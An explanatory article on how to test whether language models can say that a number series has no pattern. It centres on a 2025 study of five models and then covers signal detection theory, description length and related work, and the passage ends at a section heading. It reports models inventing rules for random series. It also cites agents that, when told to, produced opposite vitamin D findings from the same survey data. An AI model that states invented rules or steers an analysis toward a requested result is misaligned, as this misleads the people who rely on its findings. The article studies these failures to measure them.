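# Testing whether language models can say that no pattern exists

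## What the test measures, and why tests with only solvable items miss it

Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from particular cases. For example, a person might read the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and conclude that each is one more than the number before it. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the sixth number might not be 13. Scientists reason this way when they infer a law from measurements, as do analysts when they look for a trend in sales figures. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this work too.

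In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to explain number series. One example was 54, 1, 78, 7, 49, where a random generator had picked each number from the range 1 to 99. The correct answer is that the series has no pattern. A model may be very good at finding rules and still fail to give this answer, because it also has to check candidate rules against the data and report finding no rule when none fits.

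A pattern item is a test item that comes from a rule the designer wants the model to find. A null item is one the designer generates without any such rule, as a random control. Because some formula fits any data (a polynomial of degree four or less passes through any five points), the designer states a hypothesis class, the set of rules that count as patterns for the test. A null item is null relative to that set. A near-pattern item comes from a rule but is then altered. Ishikawa and colleagues' example is 8, 10, 10, 11, 12, an arithmetic series with one term off by one.

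### Four outcomes

Apart from the near-pattern items, every item either has a rule or has none, and the model either claims a rule or denies that one exists, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model claims a rule | Model claims there is no rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule present** (pattern item) | Hit | Miss |
| **Rule absent** (null item) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The names come from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone on a foggy night deciding whether a person is walking towards them. Landy points out that the same table is used in other fields. Statisticians call the false alarm a type I error and the miss a type II error. Doctors rate a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity,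 the share of healthy patients it clears.

A model that claims an item has a rule usually names the rule, and on an item that does have one, it may name the wrong one, such as "each term doubles" for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. The model is then right that a rule exists but wrong about what it is, so a careful test counts this answer separately from one that names the correct rule.

### Why pattern items alone cannot settle the matter

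A crude program can solve any arithmetic series, which changes by a fixed amount at each step, by subtracting the first term from the second and reporting the difference as the rule. It never looks at the third term. For 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 it correctly answers "add 1 each time", and on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method) of a thousand arithmetic series it scores 100%. But for 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 it answers "subtract 53 each time", which the third term contradicts.

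A more careful program checks the difference against all five terms and prints "no pattern" if the check fails. It also scores 100% on the benchmark. Adding a thousand arithmetic series would not distinguish it from the crude program, but adding a single null item, such as a random series, would. Pattern items fill only the top row of the table, where a program that always names a rule is never wrong to claim that one exists.

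Real benchmarks contain only solvable items. Ishikawa and colleagues note that MATH, a collection of mathematics problems for testing language models, includes basic arithmetic and geometric series, but that its problems are meant to be solved by explicit rules. A high score on them shows that a model can find a rule when there is one, but not what it does when there is none.

The same problem occurs in memory research. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) imagines a participant who studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 one at a time and is asked whether each was in the set. The participant says yes every time and scores 100%. This participant could have an excellent memory or be an amnesiac who says yes to everything. If the test also includes 25 new faces from the same database, the amnesiac's score drops to 50%. Wixted calls testing with only the studied faces a surprisingly common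 mistake in the literature.

A one-sided benchmark may also encourage the wrong habit. Landy derives the best policy for a yes-or-no decision from how often the signal occurs and what each kind of error costs. Where nearly every trial contains a signal, the observer should say yes on slight evidence, and if every trial contains one, the observer should simply always say yes. On a benchmark of pattern items, then, the answer "no pattern" can never earn a point, and a developer who tunes a model to such benchmarks has some incentive to train that answer out of it. (Whether this has happened to any particular model is an empirical question.)

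A test with only null items would be no better, because a program that always prints "no pattern" would get every item right. Mixing null and solvable items and reporting one percentage doesn't help much either. If the test has equal numbers of each, a program that always names a rule scores 50%, and so does a program that never names one, even though the first fails every null item and the second fails every solvable one. The report should therefore give separate scores for null and solvable items.

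Using both pattern items and null items lets a test measure discrimination and response criterion separately, which a single score combines. Discrimination is how well a model's answers separate pattern items from null items, regardless of how readily it claims a rule. The response criterion is how much evidence the model requires before it claims one. A stricter instruction might raise the criterion without changing discrimination. The model would then invent fewer rules, which looks like progress, but it would also miss more of the real ones.

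### A rule, a null answer and an abstention

The table has two columns, but a model can reply in three ways. It can state a rule, say that the item has no pattern (the null answer), or abstain, which means declining to say whether there is a rule.

People easily confuse the null answer with abstention, partly because "I don't see a pattern here" could mean either. The null answer claims that the series has no pattern, so it is correct on a null item and wrong on a pattern item. Abstention reports only that the question is still unsettled, and sometimes it is the best reply available. After the two terms 3 and 5, for example, the series could still be the odd numbers, the primes or the Fibonacci series (in which each term is the sum of the two before it), and anyone who stated a rule or said there was none would be guessing.

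Ishikawa and colleagues count the null answer, a statement that the series is random, as a success on a random series. In their discussion they also consider "I don't know" replies, an idea they take from work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce untrue statements. Both kinds of reply would reduce the number of invented rules, but only the null answer shows that the model has distinguished a random series from an ordered one. If a designer counted abstentions as null answers, a model that replied "I cannot tell" to every item would get full marks on the null items without distinguishing anything.

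### Rules that fit and rules that do not

Some false rules contradict the numbers in a series, and others fit them by chance. "Each number is 53 less than the one before" contradicts the random series 54, 1, 78, 7, 49, because 78 is greater than 1. "The numbers fall and rise in turn" fits the whole series. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 orders, and 32 of those alternate between rising and falling, so a little more than a quarter of random series of this length will have this accidental pattern.

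Over-recognition means stating a rule that the data do not support. The rule may fit the data shown or conflict with it, and two measures are needed to tell these cases apart. The false-rule rate is the share of null items on which the model states any rule, whether or not the rule fits the data shown. The contradicted-rule rate is the share of items on which the stated rule conflicts with the data shown. It also applies to pattern and near-pattern items, where "add 1 each time" is a contradicted rule for 8, 10, 10, 11, 12. A contradicted rule is the plainer failure, because the model could have caught the mistake by checking the rule against the data shown.

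To identify a rule that fits by accident, the designer needs held-out data, which are further terms or cases kept from the model and used to test the rule. The zigzag rule predicts that the sixth number will be below 49. A random draw from 1 to 99 will also be below 49 about half the time, so one held-out term is weak evidence and several are better. Someone also has to grade the answers, which are free text. Ishikawa and colleagues graded 3,620 answers with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers.

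### The same error in people

Francis Bacon described this tendency in people in 1620, writing in *The New Organon* that the human understanding is prone to suppose "more order and regularity in the world than it finds". He gave examples from the science of his day. Astronomers assumed that all the heavenly bodies moved in perfect circles. The planets' orbits are ellipses, most of them close to circles, so their mistake resembles a failure on a near-pattern item more than one on a null item. Natural philosophers added an element of fire, with its own sphere, to make a square with the three elements that the senses perceive, and they arbitrarily set the ratio of density between the elements at ten to one. Bacon counted this tendency among the "idols of the tribe", errors that belong to human nature, and Ishikawa and colleagues used the Latin name as the title of their paper.

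The psychological term for seeing patterns where none exist is apophenia. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined it in 1958 in his work on the onset of schizophrenia. According to *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, Conrad's model includes a stage, "apophany", in which the delusional meaning comes to the patient as a revelation and relieves an unbearable sense of impending doom. The word now also covers ordinary cases, such as a gambler who sees runs and cycles in roulette numbers. Unlike "over-recognition", which refers only to the answer, "apophenia" is slightly awkward for language models because Conrad's definition includes a feeling of abnormal meaningfulness, which a test of written answers doesn't measure.

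Early researchers on perception found that some people tend to say "yes, I saw it" for reasons unrelated to what their senses detect. They therefore included catch trials, on which they showed nothing, and counted how often people said yes. Researchers still use catch trials. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* describes a patient, SL, with a blind visual field, who reported no experience on 98.75% of catch trials when the task concerned orientation, but on only 70% when it concerned contrast. The paper concludes from these reports that she could tell the presence of a stimulus from its absence. That conclusion also requires her reports on trials with a stimulus, because a patient who always reported nothing would do even better on catch trials.

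The experiment in *A False-Positive Detection Bias as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy* (Grant, Balser and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to a test of rule discovery. The researchers showed 131 healthy people 216 strings of 15 letters and asked whether each string contained a word. Some strings contained a word, some contained a non-word, and some were entirely random letters. The random strings correspond to null items, and the non-word strings correspond roughly to near-pattern items. If every string had contained a word, the researchers could not have measured the bias toward false positives.

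### Where a false rule does harm

Inventing a pattern in medical survey data can do more harm than inventing a rule for five numbers. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents (language models that carry out an analysis themselves) the same American health data from 2017–2018. They told one agent to obtain evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have less depression, and the other to obtain no correlation. Both had to keep to defensible choices about whom to include, what to adjust for and how to weight the sample, and both succeeded. One reported that each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The other reported a change of +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L (95% confidence interval −0.0050 to +0.0060, p = 0.855).

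The agents did what their instructions demanded, so this is evidence of how much instructions can change an analysis, not of a model inventing a rule unprompted. Multiplying the second set of figures by ten puts both results on one scale. The interval then runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the other agent's −0.045. The analysis that "found nothing" is therefore too imprecise to exclude the effect the other agent found, and it supports an abstention, not a null answer. Nobody can check the agents against the truth either, because nobody knows for certain whether this survey belongs in the top or bottom row of the table. The designer of a generated null item knows its row in advance.

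Fa and Culjak take a scientific example from POPPER, a system Huang and colleagues built to test hypotheses by trying to refute them. An agent finds a statistically significant association between genetic variation and the activity of a gene in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and may wrongly conclude that it has evidence about how the gene is regulated. A faulty computer program tends to fail when someone runs it, but a faulty claim about a gene can stand until a laboratory does the experiment that would refute it. Fa and Culjak worry that agents now produce plausible claims at almost no cost, faster than science can verify them.

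A miss can be worse than a false alarm. For Landy's airport baggage screener, a false alarm leads to a closer search of one suitcase, while a miss may let a bomb onto a plane. A model that proposes leads for a scientist to check might reasonably use a looser criterion than one whose findings are published directly.

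## A first worked case: language models and random number series

Ishikawa and colleagues gave every model the same 724 number series in eight categories. The series included pattern items, near-pattern items and null items, so a reader can compare how one model behaves on all three.

### The series, the question and the grading

The three categories with a rule are arithmetic series; geometric series, which multiply by a fixed ratio at each step; and what the researchers call difference series, in which the gaps between terms form an arithmetic series. For example, the gaps in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Three near-pattern categories (quasi-arithmetic, quasi-geometric and quasi-difference) follow the same rules, except that one term is off by 1.

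The other two categories are the random series and the random-increasing series. A random-increasing series starts between 2 and 18 and goes up by a random amount from 1 to 10 at each step. These series are doubtful null items because they all follow the rule "each number is larger than the one before". They count as null items only if the hypothesis class excludes that rule.

Each model received five terms of a series, followed by dots. The researchers chose five because a cubic formula can fit any four numbers, which makes it too easy to supply a rule, while six or more numbers make randomness easier to see. The prompt was "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence", and it also told the model not to list all the numbers together.

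That wording assumes that a regularity exists. To find out whether models were forcing a pattern onto the numbers, the researchers reran the test with an added sentence saying that the model could reply "random" if it found no significant regularity. They call this version the random-allowing prompt.

The five models, all current in spring 2025, were GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking from Google, and Llama 3.3 from Meta. Three of them (o3, o4-mini and Gemini) are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

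The judge model for the 3,620 answers to each prompt was o3, which had agreed with the researchers' own grades more often than the other candidates in a small trial. For each answer, o3 saw the five numbers, the rule that had generated them and the model's sentence, and chose one of four grades:

1. a correct explanation that matches the generating rule;
2. a correct explanation that does not match the generating rule;
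3. an incorrect explanation;
4. a statement that the series is random.

An explanation counted as correct if it did not contradict the five numbers, even if it was too vague to reproduce them. Grades 1 and 2 counted as successes in every category, and grade 4 counted as a success in every category except the arithmetic, geometric and difference series, where a rule plainly exists.

### Results by category

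The table gives the average success rate of the five models.

| Category | Number of series | Example | Original prompt | Random-allowing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric | 81 | 3, −6, 12, −24, 48 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Difference | 100 | 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Quasi-arithmetic | 81 | 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 41.7% | 53.8% |
| Quasi-geometric | 81 | 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 | 34.1% | 44.7% |
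| Quasi-difference | 100 | 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Random-increasing | 100 | 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | 35.4% | 56.4% |
| Random | 100 | 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | 26.8% | 78.0% |

A benchmark made only of the first three rows would have shown five strong models, with one weakness in GPT-4.1's results on the difference series. Under the original prompt, GPT-4.1 explained just 36% of these series, while the other four models explained 93% or more. For 9, 14, 23, 36, 53, it answered that each step adds the next prime number, but the gaps are 5, 9, 13 and 17, and 9 is not prime. So a model can state a rule that the series contradicts even when a simple true rule exists, in this case that the gaps grow by 4.

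The models differ much more on the remaining rows. Under the original prompt, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 succeeded on between 4% and 21% of the series in each near-pattern category. The three reasoning models mostly scored between 52% and 70%, although o4-mini scored 25.9% on the quasi-geometric series. On the random series, o3 scored 52%, o4-mini 43%, Gemini 31%, GPT-4.1 8% and Llama 3.3 0%. With 100 series in the category, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the order of o3 and o4-mini is uncertain. The gap between o3 and Llama 3.3 is far too large to be due to chance.

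### What a success on a random series contains

o3 recognised 28% of the random series as random (a null answer). Its success rate on these series is higher, at 52%, because it also includes invented rules that happen to fit the five numbers. Ishikawa and colleagues report the null answers separately, so subtraction gives the share of invented rules that fit, 24%. There are exactly 100 random series, so the percentages are also counts.

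| Model | Null answers, original prompt | Rules accepted | Rules rejected | Null answers, random-allowing prompt | Rules accepted | Rules rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 92 | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| o3 | 28 | 24 | 48 | 87 | 7 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 29 | 57 | 93 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 14 | 69 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 0 | 14 |

Under the original prompt, o3 stated a rule for 72 of the 100 random series. As judge, it accepted about 24 of its own rules and rejected the other 48. The 24 is approximate because "random" is also the rule that generated these series, so the judge could have given some null answers grade 1. If it did, o3 invented slightly fewer than 72 rules.

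One of the accepted rules was o3's for the series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32. It described two alternating series, with the numbers in odd positions falling by 27 and those in even positions rising by 24. The rule fits all five numbers. The even positions are not evidence for it, since any two numbers differ by some amount, but 86, 59 and 32 are evenly spaced. About one random series in 200 has that property, and with hundreds of possible rules available, a model will find some such coincidence fairly often. Under this rule, the next number would be 72. The researchers did not test that prediction because they graded rules only against the five numbers shown.

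For the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. Reversing 54 gives 45, and adding 29 gives 74, which is the second number. Reversing 74 gives 47, and subtracting 29 gives 18, but the third number is 24, so the rule was rejected. Other answers from o3 and o4-mini used atomic numbers, football players, tarot cards and telephone country codes, and these did not fit the given numbers either.

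For o3 under the original prompt, the false-rule rate is 72% and the contradicted-rule rate is 48%. The false-rule rate is the one to use for judging whether o3 can tell a random series from an ordered one, because the alternating series above is as much an invention as the reversed digits. The contradicted-rule rate measures how often o3 proposes a rule that the visible numbers contradict. The choice of rate can change which model looks better. Gemini and o4-mini have similar false-rule rates (83% and 86%, a gap well within chance), but o4-mini has a lower contradicted-rule rate (57% against 69%).

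The study's success rate on random series is 100% minus the contradicted-rule rate, as judged by o3. This is a sound measure of contradiction, which the researchers set out to show, but it overstates how often the models recognise randomness. Under the original prompt, the models gave the null answer to an average of only 12.8% of the random series, less than half the reported success rate of 26.8%.

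### When "random" is an allowed answer

The random-allowing prompt raised average success on random series from 26.8% to 78.0%, and this time null answers made up nearly all the successes (75.8 of the 78.0 percentage points). Llama 3.3 went from 0 to 86 null answers and GPT-4.1 from 5 to 83. Both models had looked incapable of giving the null answer until one sentence was added to the prompt. Ishikawa and colleagues suspect that the models have an implicit compulsion to answer whatever the instruction asks for.

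Gemini is the exception. Its success rate on random series went from 31% to 30%, and its contradicted-rule rate from 69% to 70%. Its null answers rose from 17 to 30, but the number of rules that fitted by accident fell from about 14 to none, which cancelled the gain. On the near-pattern series it never answered "random" under either prompt.

On the pattern items, giving models a looser option for answering that no pattern exists hardly made them more likely to call real patterns random. Only o4-mini did worse, missing one more geometric series out of 81. But those items are so easy that they would not reveal a moderate loss of accuracy.

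On the quasi-difference series, o4-mini's success rate rose from 64% under the original prompt to 86% under the random-allowing prompt. All 64 successes under the original prompt were rules that fitted the numbers. Under the random-allowing prompt, only 27 of the 86 were such rules, and the other 59 were statements that the series was random. o4-mini therefore stated fewer rules that the numbers contradicted (14 instead of 36), but also less than half as many acceptable ones. The same happened to o3 on a smaller scale, with acceptable rules falling from 64 to 51. The study scores "random" as a success, but whether the change is progress depends on whether "random" is a good description of a series such as 4, 8, 11, 16, 22, which is one unit away from a simple rule.

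### Are near-pattern series harder than random ones?

With the random-allowing prompt, o3 succeeded on 94% of the random series but on only 66.7% of the quasi-arithmetic, 69.1% of the quasi-geometric and 84% of the quasi-difference series. o4-mini succeeded on 97% of the random series and on 82.7%, 45.7% and 86% of the other three types, respectively. Ishikawa and colleagues consider the lower rates on the quasi-regular series notable because these were the two best models under that prompt. In their reading, a series that almost has a rule leads the model to keep explaining when it should say that no clear rule holds, which resembles the human tendency that Bacon described.

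The comparison between random and near-pattern series is weaker than it looks, partly because it depends on the prompt. Under the original prompt, o3 scored 52% on random series and between 51.9% and 64% on near-pattern ones, so the near-pattern series were no harder. For o4-mini, two of the three near-pattern categories were easier than the random one. Allowing "random" as an answer helps most where it is the obvious reply, and it is less obvious for a series like 8, 10, 10, 11, 12.

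Near-pattern series were also not harder than random ones for every model. Gemini did far better on near-pattern series (54.3% to 69%) than on random ones (30%), even with the prompt that allowed for randomness. The researchers write that they observed the tendency in all five models. All five did invent rules, but not all of them did worse on near-pattern series.

The errors may also differ in kind. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 answered that each new term adds eight, but the last term would then be 33. The model found the rule behind the series but failed to check that every term fit it, whereas the reversed digits and the 29 have no basis in how the numbers were generated. Some answers do note the exception. For 1, −5, 25, −125, 626, Gemini described powers of −5 and added in the same sentence that the fifth term is one too large.

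### Limits, and what later tests add

The researchers state three limits. They tested five models, so the results may not hold for other current or future ones. They tried two prompts, and a better prompt might improve the results. Their judge is imprecise, so the absolute percentages may be off, although they expect the overall trend to hold. They also say that warning a model against over-interpretation could make it less willing to attempt complex reasoning, and they would prefer to remove the bias by further training.

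Another limit is that the results describe only models from 2025. Ishikawa and colleagues published the paper in November 2025, and the version names of four of the five models date them to April of that year. No one appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models. The group's later work uses other tasks. In *HYDRA*, Ishikawa, Ohba and colleagues (2026) had six models propose hypotheses about realistic situations and ways to verify them, and found success rates from 74.3% to 90.3%.

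The closest later test of number series is more encouraging. In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) took 60 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database, and sorted them with an algorithm that searches for a recurrence, a formula that computes each term from earlier ones. In one group, a recurrence fits the opening terms but none fits the whole sequence, even with 40 or more terms available. He showed three models the first 20 terms and asked for the next three terms and either a formula or a code for "no formula found".

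The models mostly returned the code for this group, although Ganeshan had predicted that they would confidently supply formulas. GPT-4o returned it on 19 of 20 sequences, Llama 3.3 on 17 of 19 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 11 of 17. Llama 3.3's 89.5% is close to its 86% on random series under the random-allowing prompt, which suggests that the wording of the original prompt was a major reason for its score of zero there. But the samples are small, and the items are not random. Every entry in the encyclopedia has some definition, so these sequences are null only relative to the recurrences that the algorithm searched. The code also does not distinguish a null answer from an abstention.

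*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models still link things too readily in other settings. The study compared nine models, the newest being GPT-5.2, with human volunteers. In one task, the model reads about good and bad deeds in two animal communities and then picks a teammate from one. The larger community has 18 good deeds and 8 bad, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so the proportions are identical. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 12%. In another task, GPT-5.2 rated the connection between ambiguous events at 6.24 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain". The human average was 4.34.

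However, the teammate task is poor evidence about null answers. A cautious chooser might prefer the community they know more about without believing that its members behave better. Mai and colleagues also discarded replies that made no explicit choice, so they would have excluded an answer such as "the two communities are equally good". The rating task has a midpoint for uncertainty, and GPT-5.2 did respond to evidence there. Its rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, and the model went wrong mainly where the evidence was ambiguous.

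## Deciding what counts as "no pattern"

The series 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 came from a random generator, yet an exact formula for it exists. If n starts at 0, the formula is

54 − 53n + 130·n(n−1)/2 − 278·n(n−1)(n−2)/6 + 539·n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

The polynomial produces all five numbers and gives 1,004 as the sixth, although the generator never produces a number above 99. Every series of five numbers fits some polynomial, so if every polynomial counted as a pattern, no such series could be a null item. Longer series have the same problem, because any fifty numbers fit a polynomial of degree 49 or less.

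Pseudo-random numbers cause a different problem. Most software calculates "random" numbers from a starting value, called a seed, that determines the whole series. The program and its seed are therefore a short and complete description of even a thousand such numbers, but nobody could infer that description from five terms. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and there are about 9.5 billion possible series of five numbers from 1 to 99, so even someone who knew the program and tried every seed would find more than one matching seed about a third of the time.

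A designer therefore has to choose a hypothesis class and limit how complex its rules may be. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes a class of 177,591 rules for generating series from the symbols 0, 1 and 2. Three of them give constant series, 360 repeat a pattern of two to five symbols, 81 compute each symbol from the one before it, and 177,147 compute each symbol from the two before it. Only 243 different series of five such symbols exist, so on average 731 rules fit each one. Without a limit on complexity, no series of length five would count as a null item for this class.

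### Description length

Description length provides such a limit. It is the number of bits needed to state a rule and its parameters. The rule counts as a discovery only if this is fewer bits than it takes to list the data.

One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and log₂ N bits distinguish N. A number from 1 to 99 takes log₂ 99 = 6.63 bits, so a list of five takes about 33 bits. The table compares this with other descriptions, allowing 3 bits to name one of eight types of rule.

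| Series | Description | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any five numbers from 1 to 99 | Plain list | 33.1 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | One of the study's 81 arithmetic series | 9.3 |
| 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | One of those series, with one term off by one | 12.7 |
| 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | Five numbers in increasing order, and which five | 29.1 |
| 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | The polynomial above | 46.1 |

The polynomial fits perfectly, but its five coefficients take more bits than the numbers they replace. Ganeshan found the same with recurrences. His program normally required a recurrence to pass two checks beyond those that determine its coefficients. When he removed the two extra checks, the results barely changed, because a recurrence with enough coefficients to fit anything takes more bits than the data. A real rule takes far fewer. For example, the Fibonacci rule takes 22 bits in his code, while listing the first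 34 Fibonacci numbers takes 759.

Describing the near-pattern series in the third row as "arithmetic, but with one term off by one" takes about 20 fewer bits than listing its terms. By this measure, the answer "random" should count as a miss for this series, although Ishikawa and colleagues counted it as a success. The random-increasing series are harder to classify, because stating that the numbers increase saves only about 4 bits.

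Vague rules also have a measurable value. The zigzag rule, "the numbers fall and rise in turn", fits a little more than a quarter of random series, so it saves just under 2 bits, which is less than the 3 bits needed to name the rule.

Rules that draw on outside knowledge also take bits to describe. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, estimates that naming one entry of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences takes almost 20 bits, about as many as three numbers from 1 to 99. Matching a sequence to an entry therefore saves nothing on three terms, but about 13 bits on five. O3's rules about tarot cards and football players would also need bits to name their source, even if they fitted.

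A description can combine rules with plain listing. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a list of 74 numbers takes 592 bits and a program that prints it takes 320. The program uses 181 of those bits to copy out an irregular stretch at the start, and generates most of the rest of the list from simple runs such as 110, 113, 116. The researchers asked language models for the shortest program that would print a given series. Two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, often returned programs that repeated the data, which gives the right output without identifying any pattern. In a sample of correct programs for text, audio and DNA, over 95% did this.

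### Why nobody can prove that no pattern exists

A designer could try to avoid choosing a class of rules by admitting every rule that a computer program can express. The Kolmogorov complexity of a series is the length of the shortest program that prints the series and then stops. Under this approach, a series would have no pattern if its Kolmogorov complexity were at least as great as its length.

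No procedure can compute this length for every series. Finding the shortest program would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they print. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones, so a candidate that is still running might or might not eventually print the series. Anyone can therefore prove that a series has a pattern by producing a short program for it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that no pattern exists.

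For example, Gzip, a common compression program that looks mainly for repetition, needs more than 592 bits for the 74 numbers. The list therefore has no pattern that Gzip can detect, even though the 320-bit program exists.

Kolmogorov complexity is also less reliable for short series. Changing the programming language can change a series's complexity by up to a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for a gigabyte of text, but for five numbers that take 33 bits to encode, it can be larger than the complexity itself.

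Hernández-Orallo uses a computable alternative, due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The sum reflects how long an exhaustive search would take to find the program, so a limit on it can exclude rules that no solver could realistically find, such as a random generator with a 32-bit seed. The search still takes a lot of computation, so Hernández-Orallo has a language model propose candidate programs instead, but it is always possible that the model missed a shorter one.

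The absence of a pattern is therefore always relative to a class. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, build this into their definition of randomness. They divide the probability of the data under a random process by its probability under a set of stated regularities, and take the logarithm. (Combined with how common rules are in the test, the same ratio gives the probability that an ambiguous item has a rule.)

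In their model of coin flips, the regularities are coins with every possible bias, all equally likely. Eight heads in a row has probability 1/256 with a fair coin and 1/9 when averaged over the biased coins, so it favours bias by about 28 to 1. Any particular sequence of four heads and four tails has probability 1/256 with the fair coin and 1/630 with the biased coins, so it favours the fair coin by about 2.5 to 1. This includes strict alternation (HTHTHTHT), because the model does not count alternation as a regularity.

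Griffiths and Tenenbaum encountered this problem in real data. In 1937, a radio programme asked listeners to write down five-symbol sequences that psychics were supposedly transmitting to them, and responses from 20,099 people survive. The model matched people's preferences well, except that it predicted far more alternating sequences than they wrote. People evidently saw alternation as a pattern, but the model's class of patterns did not include it.

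### How often a rule fits by accident

One of o3's accepted rules split the series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 into two interleaved arithmetic progressions. The chance that such a rule fits five random numbers from 1 to 99 is easy to calculate.

The two numbers in the even positions always fit the rule, so it constrains only terms 1, 3 and 5. The third must be halfway between the first and the fifth, which is possible only if those two are both odd (50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs) or both even (49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs). Each of these 4,901 pairs allows one value for the third term. There are 99³ = 970,299 possible triples, so the chance of a fit is 4,901/970,299, or about 1 in 198.

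This looks small, but a model can try many rules. With 100 independent rules of this kind, the share of random series that fit at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/198)¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Real rules overlap, which changes the figure, but it cannot exceed 100/198, or about 51%. For comparison, o3 gave rules that its judge accepted for about 24 of the 100 random series, which is what 54 independent rules would produce. (This is not an estimate of how many rules o3 tried, since the judge also accepted vague ones.)

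The same effect appears in everyday coincidences. Griffiths and Tenenbaum recount that the statisticians Diaconis and Mosteller thought coincidences were surprisingly frequent partly because people are flexible about what counts as a meaningful connection. They compared this to the birthday problem, in which a group of just 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday. Few people expect this, because they overlook how many pairs there are.

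Description length accounts for this flexibility. Under the interleaved rule, the first four numbers determine the fifth, so the numbers take 26.5 bits to describe instead of 33.1. But specifying one rule out of 100 takes another 6.6 bits, which cancels the saving. Finding a rule that fits one series in 198 therefore doesn't count as discovering a pattern if 99 other rules were equally available.

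This gives the designer a way to control accidental discoveries. If the designer fixes the code in advance and no description is the beginning of another, at most one random series in 2ᶜ can have a description at least c bits shorter than its plain list. Requiring the description to be at least seven bits shorter keeps accidental discoveries below 1%, and requiring ten bits keeps them below 0.1%, however many rules the class contains. The guarantee fails if someone assigns a rule its short name after seeing the data.

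Showing more terms also reduces accidental fits. Once the earlier terms have fixed a rule's parameters, each further term fits only if it takes one particular value out of 99, which cuts the chance of an accidental fit by a factor of roughly 99. The factor is somewhat larger for interleaved progressions, because the required value may be a fraction or lie outside the range.

| Terms shown | Terms constrained | Chance that the interleaved rule fits | Random series that fit at least one of 100 such rules |
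|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 198 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 in 39,196 | 0.25% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 5.8 million | 0.002% |

### Is an accidental fit still a true description?

The interleaved rule fits all five numbers in 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, so one could object that o3 described the series correctly and should not be marked down.

The objection would be right if the question concerned only those five numbers, but it was about the regularity in a series, and the prompt had dots after the fifth number. The answer therefore also makes a claim about what comes next. The interleaved rule predicts 72 as the sixth term, which the generator produces only once in 99 draws, and −22 as the ninth, which it cannot produce at all. Being true of the visible numbers is also too weak a standard, because "the numbers are 86, 24, 59, 48 and 32" meets it.

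An accidental fit can still be worth following up. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the current theory but may not support it strongly enough for anyone to accept it. One of their two London examples is from 1854, when the physician John Snow noticed that cholera deaths clustered around a water pump on Broad Street, which strengthened his correct suspicion that infected water spread the disease. The other is from the Second World War, when many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. R. D. Clarke later divided 144 square miles of south London, where 537 bombs had fallen, into small squares and counted the bombs in each. The counts matched what random scatter would produce. In both cases, it took more evidence or a proper test to tell whether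 the apparent pattern was real.

Held-out terms provide that test for number series, but they cannot show which rule is right when several agree on every term tested. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A2RBench*: [1, 2] becomes [2, 4], and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8]. Doubling each number turns [5, 6] into [10, 12], but a complicated polynomial that fits the examples can give the same result. They treat the simplest rule that fits as the correct one, and a scoring scheme can also reward simpler rules.

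### Choosing the length of the series and the size of the class

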